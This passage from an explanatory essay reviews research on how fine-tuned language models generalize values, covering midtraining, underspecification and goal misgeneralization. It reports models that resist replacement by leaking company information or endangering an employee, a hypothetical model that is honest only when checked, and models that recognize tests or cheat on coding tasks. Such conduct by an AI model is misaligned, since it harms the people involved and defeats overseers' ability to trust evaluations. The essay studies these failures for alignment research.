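To predict such shifts, the researchers computed an update $u_i$ for each training example. For example answers, this was the difference in activations between the given answer and the one the model would naturally have written. For preferences, it was the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. With $w_v$ for the direction that represents value $v$, the predicted shift is

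$$\hat\Delta_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^\top w_v.$$

If the predictions are accurate, the values with the highest predicted shifts should strengthen most. The correlations between predicted and actual shifts were mostly positive, and using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. Embeddings of the text alone often worked well, but they failed on a dataset of buggy code because the prompts looked like ordinary programming tasks. The model's activations gave a moderate correlation on that dataset.

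The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Many values rise and fall together with a model's general willingness to refuse requests, so a method that predicts only refusals can appear to predict dozens of values. The prediction was also wrong in one case, where a dataset meant to teach harmlessness contained pairs of answers that were both less safe than what the model would have written. Suppose the model's own answers would score 9 out of 10 for safety, the preferred answer 4 and the rejected one 2. The preferred answer is safer than the rejected one, but imitating it makes the model less safe. As with distance, the prediction depends on how the model behaved before training.

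A harmful request and the same request disguised as a bedtime story can be far apart in a model's activations, although people easily see that the requests are the same. Li and colleagues trained models to have similar activations for actions that people judged similarly, without training the models' answers. They used about 251,000 human judgements of everyday actions, sorted into ten moral categories such as care, harm and betrayal.

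During this training, the correlation between Qwen3 8B's similarities and the human ones rose from 0.06 to 0.24, while the attack success rate fell from 24.2% to 15.1%. Late in training, the correlation dropped again and attacks became more successful, which suggests the link isn't just a result of both changing over time. Across 21 measurements from this run, similarity to human judgements explained about 86% of the variation in attack success.

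The link did not hold under ordinary preference training on the same judgements, where the similarity hardly changed but the success rate of attacks rose from 24.5% to 36.6%. The similarity measure also describes a whole model, so it can show that one version is safer than another but not which prompts either will fail on.

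## Can two models trained on the same data generalize to different values?

Researchers have produced several pairs of models that were trained on the same data but generalize to different values. Data density can't predict these differences, because a density score depends only on where the training inputs lie. If two models learned from the same inputs but behave differently on a new one, the score is the same for both, so a prediction based on it alone will be wrong for at least one of them.

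### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer trains the bookkeeping model on 10,000 chats and rewards honest answers. Graders can reward honesty only where they can check it, so every chat contains a claim they could check. The model might learn the rule "be honest" or the rule "be honest when someone can check." Both rules produce the same answers in all 10,000 chats and differ only in the new job.

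| Email to a supplier | Distance from the training chats | "Be honest" | "Be honest when checked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier can check the claim | 0.30 | Truth | Truth |
| The supplier can't check the claim | 0.31 | Truth | Lie |

Suppose we use the distance of 0.31 to forecast a probability $p$ that the model will lie. The forecast is the same for both models. For the honest model, which never lies, the error is $p$. For the model that lies whenever nobody can check, the error is $1-p$. The average error is therefore one half, whatever $p$ we choose.

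A distance computed from each trained model's activations could differ between the two models. But an honest model might also, for harmless reasons, represent whether anyone can check, so a larger distance would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

Probability theory shows why more chats of the same kind don't help. Let $H$ be the rule "be honest" and $C$ the rule "be honest when checked". After training examples with inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, the odds between them are

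$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{data})}{P(C \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(C)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, H)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, C)}.$$

If someone can check the claim, both rules predict an honest answer, so even a million such examples leave the odds unchanged. If rule $C$ would produce an honest answer half the time when nobody can check, each honest answer in such a case doubles the odds in favour of $H$, and ten multiply them by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

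Neural networks don't calculate these odds, but the formula is still a useful guide. The result depends on the network's bias toward each rule before training and on the examples where the rules disagree, and a count of nearby training examples doesn't measure either of these.

### Random seeds and a coin

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs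 they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear relation to its accuracy on pixelated ones.

Language models can vary even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*). Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on examples similar to the training data. They then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A density score computed from the training sentences would have been identical for all 100 copies.

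D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the training data is misleading. For example, some photographs of skin cancer show ink marks a doctor drew around the suspicious spot, and a classifier can learn to look for the ink. Every copy would tend to learn that mistake, so someone who studied the data could predict it. When the copies disagree, that person could at best predict how often such models fail on average.

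These are differences in competence, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that goals can be underspecified too. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level, avoids enemies and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level.

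Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed randomly in only the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere.

Neither agent saw a coin in the middle of a level during training, so a coin there is outside the support of both training sets. The nearest training coin is 50% of the level's width away for the agent that ignores the coin, and 30% away for the agent that collects it. The main difference, though, is that the collecting agent's training set contains levels where going right and getting the coin are different things.

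A little variety in the training data isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region around it. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The training data fitted "go to lines" and "go to yellow things" equally well, so the agents' preference for colour must have come from the network or the training method.

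### Cheese preferences and the reasons behind them

Earlier training can also determine which values a model learns when several fit the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic researchers developed for this purpose. A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave. Before alignment training, the researchers train the model on many invented documents that discuss its spec and the reasons for it. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

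Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese:

1. Write two specs that recommend the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explains them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things.
2. Train one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the affordability spec, and another copy on documents about the America spec.
3. Fine-tune both copies on the same chats, which express the cheese preferences without giving a reason.
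4. Test the copies on subjects that the chats never mentioned.

The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the values less strongly. Any density score based on the chats would have been the same for both copies.

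Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and found smaller and less consistent effects. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the models learned from the chats, or just made the models more pro-American or more thrifty directly. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, the effect of combining the two stages is

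$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

This was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and not clearly different from zero in the other five. For Llama, it was 0.160 for the America spec and −0.040 for the affordability spec. The team ran each condition only once and had to reconstruct some of the data, so these figures are rough. They weaken the claim that midtraining controls how a model interprets later examples. A density score computed from the chats would miss the documents' influence regardless of how the documents worked.

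Baines and colleagues' main experiment largely answers the objection that the copies did not learn from the same data, since the documents are training data too. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and the other described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Both sets followed the same plan of titles, audiences and formats, so they would score much alike on a measure of subject and style.

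The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. In new cases where the two differed, the model with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. The model with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

This result was fragile. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter led the charter model to follow the charter only 13% of the time. The same change in the other direction lowered the profit model's rate of profitable choices from 92% to 46%.

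The formula for the odds suggests why so few examples can have such a large effect. Each of the 8,028 ambiguous examples multiplies the odds by 1, so only the other 164 change them. Even if each of these favours profit by only 1.5 to 1, together they multiply the odds by $1.5^{164}$, or about $10^{29}$. The same 164 examples would hardly change a density estimate.

In ordinary chats, the charter models trained with and without the 2% of profit examples discussed and endorsed the charter at about the same rate, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the change either.

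### From simple chats to an email agent

The Anthropic study also tested whether good behaviour can extend far beyond the fine-tuning data. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. They midtrained models on documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on one-turn chats. They tested the models in the earlier scenario, where a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The agent could try to prevent this by leaking company information or putting an employee in danger.

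| Model | Before | Chats with written reasoning | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are average misbehaviour rates. For Qwen2.5, the email scenario is equally far from the chats in the last two columns, but one version misbehaves almost ten times as often as the other. An alarm based on that distance would treat both versions the same, so it would be mostly right about only one of them.

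The models behaved well in a scenario far from the example answers, but the documents had discussed its subject, self-preservation, at length. With enough chats, the documents may become unnecessary. When the researchers increased the number of chats to 80,000, Qwen3 came close to zero misbehaviour without midtraining, as long as the chats included written reasoning.

The content of the documents also affected behaviour. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with the more detailed rules, and 2% with the reasons.

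Baines and colleagues confirmed the main result on the email agent but again found it sensitive to conflicting examples. Their own version of Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6% of the time. The rate rose to 31% when 2% of its fine-tuning answers went against the spec, and to 67% when 20% did, about the same as with no alignment training. The documents still helped at the 2% level, where the rate without them was 65%.

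### Why did OpenAI get a different result?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports that training on documents about AI behavior had little lasting effect outside situations like those the documents described. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same further training, which consisted of example answers and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, and included no safety training.

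On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the good-AI version did best and the bad-AI version did worst, as expected. In more realistic chats, the difference mostly disappeared. The good-AI version did better on a blackmail test, but the bad-AI version did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both versions did at least as well as the version with no documents. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on all these broader tests, and it improved behaviour on every chat test except blackmail.

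The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who had found a much stronger effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and documents about AIs in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the data. On multiple-choice questions about the same situations, a model trained without these documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The rate was 51% with documents about AIs that took the harmful action and 9% with documents about AIs that took the good one. The two sets of documents covered much the same situations, so similar coverage again led to very different behaviour. The documents about good actions also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no documents.

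The studies differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| Study | Training after the documents | Test | Effect of good documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chats that follow the same spec | Email agent | Misbehaviour of 5% instead of 48% on Qwen2.5 |
| Tice and colleagues | Example answers and preferences, some about safety | Multiple-choice questions | Harmful choices of 9% instead of 34% |
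| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning | Realistic chats and agent tasks | No consistent effect |

In the Anthropic study, later training gave the model practice in following the principles that the documents explained, while OpenAI's later training was unrelated to its documents. Tice and colleagues used easier tests that were closer to their documents, and the tests closest to the documents in OpenAI's study also showed an effect. This fits the finding on emergent misalignment that the effects of training weaken with distance from the training data.

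The type of later training probably matters too. Baines and colleagues trained Gemma 4 26B on the ambiguous dispatch cases, using either example answers or reinforcement learning. The charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 percentage points with example answers, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. A version that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. It had retained the information in the documents, but that information no longer determined its choices.

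I suspect the gap comes more from the lack of related practice in OpenAI's later training than from the documents, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

### The same conversations with a different reward

Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe an experiment at OpenAI in which they replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations. These conversations tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They rewarded the model for meeting each conversation's criteria for a good answer.

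Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its improvement averaged 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, while results on three were significantly worse. Part of the change came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. But on questions that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

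The researchers trained a model on conversations about health alone to test how far the effect spreads. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests about other subjects. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A chat about medication looks very different from a programming task, so measuring distance by subject would have given little reason to expect this improvement.

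Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that both may depend on a general tendency towards honesty. If so, a defender of density could say that the tasks are close together in a space that represents honesty. A further experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations from the full set but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the one with the original rewards improved significantly on seven. The prompts were identical, so they were equally close to every test in any fixed space, and the difference came from what training rewarded.

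The same later data can also affect two models differently. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and then measured their behaviour on other subjects. On one general test of alignment, the score fell by 0.36 for a model from before the reinforcement learning and by 0.08 for the model trained on beneficial traits. The comparison can't show whether the beneficial rewards caused the difference, because a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the model equally hard to change.

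These results don't conflict with OpenAI's midtraining study, because the two tested different things. OpenAI varied the earlier documents, then rewarded all three versions of the model for solving problems correctly. Jagadeesh and colleagues varied the reinforcement learning and rewarded good conduct directly.

### Does filling the gaps help?

Seth Herd proposes broadening the training data, a natural remedy if failures come from missing examples. The CoinRun results support this when the new examples distinguish the intended goal from competing ones. For the bookkeeping model, examples that reward honesty in unchecked cases would do this.

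Adding good data can also make a model behave worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that bad examples with little effect on their own can become harmful when a developer adds clean examples that contrast with them. The model then learns to behave badly, but mainly when some feature that only the bad examples had is present.

Their explanation involves the same mechanism as the CoinRun remedy, in which contrasting levels taught the agent that the reward depended on the coin, but with a harmful result. If a feature accompanies every bad example, those examples don't show whether the bad behaviour belongs to the feature or to the task as a whole. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task, so the model learns to misbehave when the feature is present.

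Clean data doesn't usually do this, and the effect depends on how closely the clean data resembles the bad data. But the result is a problem for any method that judges training data one piece at a time, because the clean examples are harmless and a test of the bad examples alone may find almost nothing wrong.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that common repairs for emergent misalignment, including mixing good data with the bad and fine-tuning on good data afterwards, can hide the problem in a similar way. The repaired models did well on standard tests, but some still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data. The repairs often reduced misbehaviour on those prompts too, so they may be worth using, but a developer can't conclude from good results on standard tests that the problem has gone.

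For these models, the dangerous prompts are close to the training data, so a score that counts all nearby examples would rate them as well covered. Measuring distance from just the bad examples might identify these prompts, but the developer would already have to know which examples are bad.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that is honest only when checked will pass any honesty test that it recognizes as a test, so testing, like training, can fail to distinguish it from a model that is always honest.

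Suppose the bookkeeping model lies in 10% of the cases where it thinks nobody will check, and it recognizes 95% of tests. It then lies in only 0.5% of tests, so a developer who runs 200 of them should expect to see one lie. In 1,000 real emails with the same opportunity, it would lie about 100 times. A density score would be nearly the same for the test and the real email, because a good test closely resembles real use. The model may be telling them apart by a small detail, such as a supplier's name that sounds invented.

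This possibility also affects the studies above. OpenAI notes that documents about AI safety might make a model better at recognizing tests instead of better behaved. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this by separately examining 16 evaluations built from real users' data, whose prompts contain fewer signs of a test. Their model improved on 14 of the 16, so recognizing artificial tests can't explain the whole effect. But the average gain on these 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with an implied gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some of that gap may come from the model recognizing tests, and some from differences in what the evaluations measured.

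A developer could use the density ratio to look for such signs. If a classifier can easily separate test prompts from real ones, the model probably can too, which makes the test results less trustworthy. A classifier that does no better than guessing is mildly reassuring, although a capable model may notice details that the classifier misses.
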